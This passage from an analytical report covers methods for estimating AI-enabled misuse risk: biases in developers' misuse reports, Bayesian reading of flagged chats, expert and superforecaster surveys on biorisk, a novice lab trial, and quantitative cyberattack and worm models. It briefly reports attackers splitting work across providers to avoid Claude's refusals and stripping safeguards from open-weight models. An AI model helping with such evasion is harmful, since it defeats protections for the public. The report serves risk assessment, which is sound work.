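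Changes in detection can look like changes in behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model each year and the developer catches and bans 10% of them, or 100 people. If the number of misusers falls to 500 but the developer catches 30%, bans rise to 150 even though misuse has halved.

Anthropic updated its detection tools after studying the 832 accounts, so a later total will partly reflect the new tools. Its September 2026 report also added conventional weapons development as a category. More people may have been using Claude for such work, or the company may have become better at finding it. Detection can also depend on luck. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp.

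Some attackers never appear in a developer's records because they use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models gave substantially more help with complex crimes after being retrained to remove their safeguards. Attackers who want that help have a reason to leave monitored services. A fall in suspicious requests to one company could therefore mean that people have given up or that they have gone elsewhere.

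The developers have seen attackers divide their work in this way. One platform in Anthropic's report used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. As OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains, an operation may use different models for different parts of its work. Each company then sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. If two companies recognise the same operation, adding their totals will count it twice.

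The attackers whom developers catch may also be the less capable ones. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a wish to do harm are often unsophisticated, while skilled attackers present their work as legitimate research. This is a particular problem for Righetti's model, which depends on the willingness rate among people capable of an attack. A developer could find hundreds of angry people who have no chance of making a weapon and miss the one specialist who could make one. Estimating the willingness of capable people from those who were caught could make the rate far too high or far too low.

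Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. A hundred attackers repeating a familiar method might get less space than one who invents a new one. Anthropic also says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of such cases in earlier reports is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

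Even what attackers say they have done can be misleading. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation whose staff had used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they had also asked it to find incidents they had not been involved in but could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all their claims and did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

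### How much one flagged conversation shows

A conversation about violence is stronger evidence of an attack if people who are not planning one rarely have such conversations. A juror in California reasoned in much this way about a man's ChatGPT history, which prosecutors had used to argue that he started a fire that became the deadly Palisades fire of 2025. The history included a request for a picture of a burning city. Thubron (2026), in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, reported that the juror thought the conversations proved nothing and said that she talked to the chatbot all the time. The jury could not agree, with ten of the twelve members favouring the defence.

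Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A developer has 100 million users, ten of whom will make a real attempt at a mass-casualty attack in the coming year. Its detection system flags half of those ten. It also flags one in 10,000 of the other users, who may be novelists, students, safety testers or people venting their anger. The probability that a flagged user is a real attacker is

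P(attacker | flag) = (0.5 × 0.0000001) / (0.5 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.0005

The flag raises the probability that a user is planning an attack from one in ten million to only about one in 2,000, because real attackers are 5,000 times as likely as other users to trigger it. If the developer reported every flagged user to the police, it would report about 10,000 people who were not planning an attack along with five who were.

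Further checks can raise the probability much more. Suppose the developer's staff read each flagged conversation and refer 80% of the real attackers to the police, but only 1% of the others. The police then look for evidence outside the conversation, such as preparations for an attack. They find what looks like evidence against three of the four remaining attackers and one of the 100 other people.

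| Stage | Real attackers | Other people | Share who are real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | about 100 million | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the system | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Passed to the police by staff | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Police find apparent preparations | 3 | 1 | 75% |

A flagged case that reaches the last stage is more likely than not to be a real attempt, although the process has missed seven of the ten attackers. The final probability also depends on how many attackers there were at the start. The same evidence would give 23% if there were only one attacker among the 100 million users, and 97% if there were 100. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the number of attackers before interpreting the flags.

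The total number of flags would barely help with that estimate. With one real attacker, the system would produce about 10,000 flags on average, and with 100, about 10,050. If false flags rose by half a percent, perhaps after a popular film about terrorism, the total would grow as much as it would from a hundredfold increase in attackers. The number of cases in which police find apparent preparations is much more informative, because the same increase in attackers would raise it from about one to 31 on average.

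### Records that would make estimates possible

Developers could make their counts usable by publishing the number of flags of each kind alongside the number of active users, and by saying when they changed their detection systems. Running the old and new systems on the same sample of conversations would show how much of an increase came from better detection. Developers could also count suspected individuals or groups as well as accounts, and compare cases with other developers to avoid counting the same operation twice.

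After each report, the police would need to tell developers whether they had found no crime, a threat, preparations or an attack. Investigating a small random sample of flags would not provide the same information. In the invented example, a sample of 200 would contain 0.1 real attackers on average, so it would usually contain none. Follow-up would have to cover the most serious cases, and staff would have to record how they chose them.

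Analysts also need to know how many attackers the system misses. One way to estimate this is to check whether a developer had flagged attackers whom police discovered by other means, such as a tip from a relative. If a developer had flagged 10 of 20 such people with accounts, the estimated detection rate would be about 50%. That estimate would probably be too high, because people careless enough to alarm their relatives may also be careless with a chatbot. An analyst could use a detection rate for the whole process to scale up the number of confirmed attackers, as with unrecorded ricin plots.

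None of this would reveal attackers who use open-weight models. To find them, police could record in every plot they investigate whether the suspect used AI, which model, and what help it gave. They would need both sides of the conversation, but in the Brazilian case OpenAI reportedly gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. They would also need a comparison group, because finding that 70% of plotters had used a chatbot would mean little if 70% of other people their age had too.

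Better records could soon produce useful rates for scams and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count, but they would help much less with catastrophic misuse. If people attempted it once a decade on average, even a perfect record would contain no attempts in about nine years out of ten.

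## Asking experts and forecasters

When there are too few past attacks to calculate a rate, an analyst can ask well-informed people how likely they think an attack is. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. The participants may be specialists in biology, weapons or terrorism, or superforecasters chosen for their forecasting record.

### How an elicitation works

The organisers start with a question that someone could later settle, such as "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" Even then, someone may have to judge a disputed case. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how a 2022 tournament planned to judge such cases for laboratory accidents. If nobody knew where an epidemic had started, a panel would estimate the chance that it had escaped from a laboratory, and a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event.

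The organisers can then ask the question again on an assumption, such as that AI has reached a certain test score. The difference between the two answers is not purely the effect of that ability. Someone who imagines AI passing a hard test years early may conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise their estimate for that reason. The answers also have to fit together. If p is the chance that the assumption comes true,

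overall risk = p × (risk if true) + (1 − p) × (risk if false)

If a person puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if the assumption holds, they can consistently give the assumption at most a 20% chance of holding, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

Participants first answer alone, so that the most senior or talkative person doesn't set the number for everyone. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) recommends asking each person for a range and their reasoning, and testing the questions on a small group first. Participants then compare answers and reasons. In the 2022 tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and specialists discussed their forecasts in separate groups before submitting new ones. One study of AI-assisted cyberattacks used the Delphi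 method, which keeps answers anonymous between rounds. Discussion can correct a misreading or bring out a fact that only one person knew. It can also lead people to copy each other, so closer agreement afterwards doesn't always mean better estimates.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five people estimate a yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 2.2%, nearly all of it from the last answer. If that answer were 20%, the mean would rise to 4.2%, but the median, or middle answer, would still be 0.1%. Surveys of rare risks usually report medians for this reason, but a median describes the typical participant and may be the wrong number for a decision. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10% amounts to a 2% risk.

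### The 2025 survey of biological risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

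| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Righetti's central estimate was 0.15%, and the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model gave similar medians. The survey's 0.3% is twice that, even though its cut-off for deaths is ten times higher. But the survey did not limit the cause to a few people acting alone. In a later survey by the same institute, "human-caused" included accidents. If the 2025 participants understood the term the same way, part of their 0.3% reflects accidents rather than misuse.

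The experts thought that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points), as shown in the last row. In the scenario for that row, developers protect their models against attempts to get round the safeguards, the law prevents them from releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download, and major economies make DNA suppliers check their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with much stricter rules, and a single company could not achieve it by improving its own model.

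One of the assumed abilities already existed. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the non-profit that developed the virology test, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a team of top virologists on it. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also acquired another of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

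The experts gave the 1.5% figure for a hypothetical world in which AI passed the test much sooner than they expected, so it may not have been their estimate once AI actually did. On learning the result, they might have decided that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or that the test was easier. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute put a similar question to 77 people after publishing the o3 result. The median was again 0.3%, although this time an outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that many people either decided the test was easier than they had thought or had not heard about the result.

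Participants in the second survey disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200. The charts from the 2025 survey give a 95% confidence interval around each median, which is easy to mistake for the spread of the answers. The interval shows how much the median might change if the institute asked another group of similar experts, so it can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely.

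### A laboratory test of the forecasts

Nobody can check the 0.3% until 2028 is over, and even then one year will be little evidence of whether it was right. The 77 participants had also made forecasts that could be checked within months, about a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could search the internet but not use AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus. The main question was how many would complete a sequence of three core tasks.

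| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

All three groups' median forecasts were too high. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the forecasting groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from one trial.

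The forecasts were much less accurate for the AI group than for the group without AI. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. If the true rate without AI had been the forecast 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been 9%, so that forecast could have been roughly right.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out the slightly more than twofold increase that the forecasters expected. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from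 all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### How the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

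This is a small change for people who had overestimated the AI group's success rate fivefold, but there are good reasons for it. The trial measured what novices could do when given a laboratory and materials, not how many people want to cause an epidemic, what trained biologists could do with AI, or how often laboratories have accidents. Forecasters who attributed most of the risk to accidents or skilled attackers had little reason to revise their estimates.

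Other answers suggest that the risk estimates were only loosely connected to beliefs about the trial. In the first survey, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median risk estimate was 0.3%. When the institute asked forecasters to assume that 25% of the AI group would succeed in a future trial, compared with 5% of the other group, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. A forecaster who already expected 27% to succeed should have included most of that risk in the first estimate, although the two situations differ slightly and the medians may come from different forecasters.

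The forecasters' median prediction for a repeat of the trial with newer models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have been too quick to assume that little would change. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Better models could help novices a good deal more if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but accurate advice would make less difference if the main problem was a lack of practical skill.

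Only another laboratory trial can settle this, but the newer studies have mostly tested people at computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about novices' laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial that compared two models' help with planning. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

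Test scores are a poor substitute for such trials. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55–61% on the virology test on their own, while novices using AI scored 28%. The survey's 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI reaching a certain score on this test, but an attacker would also have to get the right answers out of the model, recognise them and act on them.

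### The 2005 survey and what followed

Older surveys can be checked against more years of events. Richard Lugar, a US senator who campaigned against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, asked security experts about four kinds of attack in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). He sent out 132 questionnaires and received 85 replies.

| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
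|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had happened by 2024, and they call the experts' ability to predict poor. The record counts against the experts, but less than it seems to. If the ten-year means were correct and the four kinds of attack were independent, the chance of no attack in ten years would still have been 20%. If the yearly risk had stayed the same until 2024, the chance of no attack by then would have been about 5%. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues also use Bayes' theorem to revise the survey's ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack after the period passed without one, and the mean falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

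The answers themselves give more reason for doubt. On the ten-year chemical question, three experts answered 0% and three answered 100%. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which would mean the second five years added no risk. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of the answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Many people probably wrote 50%, which can mean "I don't know".

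Lugar warned that his survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", and he had chosen people whose opinions he valued. Booker and colleagues found that most later works citing the survey ignored this warning. Some also misstated the event that respondents had assessed. For example, one paper in a collection of citations from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question was about an attack anywhere in the world.

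### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute also ran, was more careful. It had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk. Williams gives these medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
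| Expected number of biological attacks by non-state groups that kill at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number that kill at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |

The two groups differ a hundredfold on extinction. The first two rows come from the final survey, which only seven of the experts answered. The experts' answers look inconsistent. They thought a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was more likely than the superforecasters did, but their median answer for attacks with 100,000 deaths was zero, both for states and for other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the overall risk to particular causes, or may have had other causes in mind.

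Adding up experts' median estimates for separate threats can miss a risk that every expert believes in. Suppose three experts each see a 6% chance of catastrophe, but one expects it to come only from terrorists, one only from a state and one only from an accident. For each cause, two of the three experts answer zero, so the median is zero. The three medians then add up to zero, although the median for the overall risk is 6%.

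The forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, but most counted only attacks that met each question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about attacks. The organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction out of the discussions because written arguments might have given attackers ideas. Studies that ask people to estimate the likelihood of misuse will often face this difficulty, since the reasoning outsiders need to check an estimate may be unsafe to publish.

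### Opposite answers from similar models

Experts who divide the problem into steps, rather than guess the overall probability, may still reach very different estimates. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn multiplied estimates of how often terrorists would try to get a bomb by their chances of success at each stage. His illustrative figures gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), John Mueller listed twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome. He calculated that a group with an even chance of overcoming each one would succeed in about one in a million attempts.

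Bunn's figure covers a decade and Mueller's covers a single attempt, but this difference does not explain the gap between them. Even with ten attempts in a decade, Mueller's figure would give a chance of about one in 100,000 for the whole decade.

The overall estimate depends heavily on the number of steps and the chance of success at each. Twenty steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about one in a million, but with a 90% chance each they give 12%. Few people could say with confidence whether 50% or 90% is closer for a step that nobody has observed. A long list of steps also tends to give too low an estimate if the later chances are not conditional on passing the earlier steps. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras finds that analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism and nuclear war differ widely.

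Converting an estimate to a different time period can at least show that it is implausible. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, objected that 20% a year amounts to nearly 90% over ten years and 99% over twenty. The blogger, who was also worried about nuclear terrorism, would have put the yearly chance at about a tenth of Garwin's figure.

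### Why a good record may not carry over

Superforecasters earn the title by predicting fairly common events whose outcomes they soon learn. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 such events a 30% chance and another gives each a 60% chance. If the events are independent and 15 of them happen, that result is about 10,000 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's.

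Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, and that 1% is correct. There is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without an attack. If they do, the record will fit the 0.01% forecast slightly better, even though that forecast was too low by a factor of 100.

The usual scoring rules hardly penalize such errors either. The Brier score, a common one, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% receives almost none. A forecaster can therefore reach the top of the rankings without learning to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, although the higher probability implies a hundred times as many expected deaths.

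Williams therefore leaves open whether superforecasters' short-term accuracy extends to questions like those in the tournament. The laboratory trial offers a little evidence. The 15 people who best predicted its results had put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77. That difference is small next to the 200-fold range in the middle half of the answers, so singling out those 15 did little to narrow the risk estimate.

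Williams suggests asking more questions that resolve soon and bear on the larger risk, such as how many DNA suppliers will screen their orders voluntarily. Forecasters would then get feedback on some of the beliefs behind their estimates. Feedback on how many people would attempt an attack is much harder to provide, because neither the forecasters nor the organisers would learn of most attempts.

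## Cyberattack models: attackers, attempts and success

Criminals and states attack computer systems every day, so an analyst of cyberattacks can start from recorded attacks and ask experts only how AI would change them. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method for doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, described the general procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine types of attack. For each type, they calculate

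Yearly risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × harm per success

An attacker can be one person, a criminal group or a state agency. The number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes a year gives the total attempts a year, which is the threat term in the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula. Harm is measured in US dollars.

The nine scenarios range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include sabotage of electricity companies and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The team left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so an increase in risk across most of the nine would be weak evidence that AI increases the risk of cyberattacks in general.

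Most of these attacks are ordinary crimes. The closest to a catastrophe is sabotage of a large electricity company by attackers who aim to cause billions of dollars in losses. Even for this attack, the calculation gives an average yearly loss, not the probability of a very large one. Murray and colleagues accept that experts find extreme outcomes hard to judge, and that decision-makers may prefer to know how likely losses are to exceed a given amount.

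### Setting the baseline

The baseline is the risk in a world where attackers don't use AI or gain nothing from it. The team estimated it from news reports, police and government data, and security companies' publications, mostly covering the previous two or three years. One specialist reviewed the numbers for each scenario, and the team usually accepted any corrections.

In one scenario, criminals use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people with around $1 million to spend, and they seek an average payment of roughly $100,000. The baseline has about 200 such groups.

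There are many records of cybercrime, but the number of attempts and the success rate are hard to know because attackers mostly publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Some of the recorded attackers may also have used AI. The team defined the baseline as a world in which AI cannot solve even the easiest of their test tasks, but by May 2024 GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of the tests they used. If AI contributed to the baseline attacks, the model will understate how much AI has added to the risk.

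To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. They kept only the stages at which failure would end the attack. An expert estimates the chance of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the one before, and multiplying these estimates gives the overall chance of success. With invented numbers, four stages with chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 50% give a 10% chance of success. If AI raised the first three to 90%, 70% and 65%, the overall chance would double to about 20%.

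This treats every stage as either a success or a failure. A real attacker might get through a stage but alert the defenders, which would lower the chance of success at later stages.

### From test scores to losses

The team linked each factor to one of two tests of AI models. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each of several tasks of increasing difficulty, an estimator assumes that AI can do that task and all the easier ones, then estimates how many groups would attack, how often, and with what success. With these estimates, the team can look up new values for every factor when a better model appears, without going back to the experts.

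The assumption that models solve tasks in order of difficulty is the weak point. OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added up those ranks and treated the model as if it could do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This credited it with 12 tasks it had failed and ignored the three hardest it had solved. Neither test covers skills such as deceiving employees or negotiating a ransom, so estimates for those parts of an attack depend on a guess about how well hacking ability predicts such skills.

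The following example shows how changes in the factors combine. The 200 groups come from the team's baseline, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times | 24% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times | 24% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 20% | 2 times | 41% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times | 11% |
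| Yearly risk | $100 million | $540 million | 5.4 times | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, the risk grows more than fivefold even though no factor more than doubles. For the same reason, the team's method, used in the last column, divides up the increase by comparing the logarithms of the individual increases.

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all the factors from the ranges of one randomly chosen expert. This matters because someone who expects AI to help attackers in one way often expects it to help in others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. The first expects sixteen times the risk and the second expects no increase, so the average is 8.5 times the risk. Averaging each factor separately would give 1.5 for each, and multiplying those averages would give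 only about five times the risk.

With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was in fraud by amateurs. The estimated risk was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks. The main cause of the change varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI greatly increased the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies but made only a modest difference for large ones. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because a language model produced most of them.

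### What nine experts disagreed about

The team asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and so gave 50 sets of answers per round. Each set included a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts then answered again on their own.

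The experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers and attempts, and the amount of harm) than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 60% chance can rise by at most two-thirds, whereas 200 groups could become 250 or 5,000.

They also had substantive reasons to disagree. Some thought that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware trade was gaining the trust of other criminals, which AI would not provide. Others expected newcomers to work alone, especially in countries with weak policing. On the number of attempts, some argued that AI would save attackers a lot of technical work, while others doubted that groups would want to attack more often and attract attention. These disagreements are about how criminals behave, so better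 tests of AI models are unlikely to settle them.

A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their answers are further from everyone else's. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

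### Language models as estimators

One scenario had taken so much of the experts' time that the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effect of AI in the other scenarios. The model answered as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. The team dropped the second round after finding that it made little difference.

A human expert checked all the estimates for implausible ones, and the team compared the language model's answers with those of the nine experts on the scenario they shared. For chances of success, the two differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

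The comparison therefore supports using language models in place of experts to estimate chances of success, but not to estimate the number of attempts. It measures only how closely the experts and the language model agree. Nobody knows the true values, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, the estimated risk oddly fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools could slow skilled attackers, which is possible. But the team found another cause in the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

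To see why this matters, take a quantity with a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 1,200. The team calculates the mean of such a range as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives 350. Suppose the language model's estimate for AI-assisted attackers is most likely 220, with a range from 150 to 290. The mean is then 220. The most likely value has gone up by 10%, but the mean has fallen by 37%, only because the second range leaves out the high values. An analyst could avoid this error by asking for the change from the baseline instead of a new range.

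### When the baseline is zero

Multiplying a baseline by an increase works only if the baseline is above zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If none of them has ever tried, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and even a thousandfold increase leaves them at zero. This seriously limits the method's use in assessing catastrophic misuse, where a common worry is that AI will let people attempt attacks that were previously beyond them.

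The analyst has to estimate the number of attempts directly. Suppose there are a million unskilled hackers and AI makes 1% of them capable of such an attack. If each of those 10,000 people had a five-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, there would be an average of 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. If the chance were 500 in a million, there would be five a year. The tests can help estimate the 1%, but there is no record of these attacks to help the analyst choose between the two rates of willingness.

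A base rate from another kind of attack may help, as it does in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. But if nobody has thought of the attack, there are no numbers to multiply, and Murray and colleagues say their method cannot be used.

### A model of computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Unskilled attackers released many worms around 2000, before better security made it too difficult. These releases are evidence of how willing such attackers are to attack when they can. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used this history in a model for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation.

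They consider worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage in 2017. For each class of attacker, they multiply capability (the chance that members of the class could launch such a worm within a year), willingness (the chance that at least one member would do so if able) and damage. Because willingness assumes capability, it can be high even for a class that cannot currently attack, which avoids the problem of a zero baseline.

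Halstead and Righetti compare two scenarios. In the baseline, AI does not improve further after the survey. In the other, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to overcome the main technical obstacle in three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute helped them survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in two waves. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. The 13 superforecasters answered again in December 2025 and January 2026, but only four experts did. The table gives median estimates of willingness from the second wave, along with the authors' own estimates.

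| Class of attacker | Approximate number | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Some leading cyber states | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for individuals are high because, among a million hobbyists, at least one is very likely to be willing to cause destruction, even if almost all the others are not. The paper also cites between four and nine destructive worm attacks by such people from 1998 to 2005.

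The main disagreement is about organised groups and states. Halstead and Righetti give low figures because criminal groups don't want to provoke the police, and because a worm can spread back to the country that released it. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but also damaged Russian companies. Criminal groups were probably capable of launching destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but none is known to have released one expecting it to cause national-scale damage. The experts were much less reassured, but there were only four of them, so their median is just the average of the middle two answers.

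These disagreements affect how much difference AI appears to make. Suppose that without the new AI, the chance of being capable is zero for hobbyists, 1% for individual professionals, 10% for teams, 50% for the middle group of states and 100% for the most capable. Then suppose AI raises only the figure for individual professionals, to 25%. The capability figures are invented, but the willingness figures come from the table. If pᵢ is capability times willingness for class i, and the classes act independently, the chance of at least one attack is one minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ) terms.

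| Source of willingness figures | Yearly chance of a worm without new AI | With new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6% | 25% |
| Experts | 57% | 66% |
| Superforecasters | 22% | 41% |

AI increases the risk fourfold with the authors' figures but by only about a sixth with the experts', because the experts think a state may well attack without AI. An estimate of how many times AI multiplies the risk therefore depends partly on assumptions about what states would do without it.

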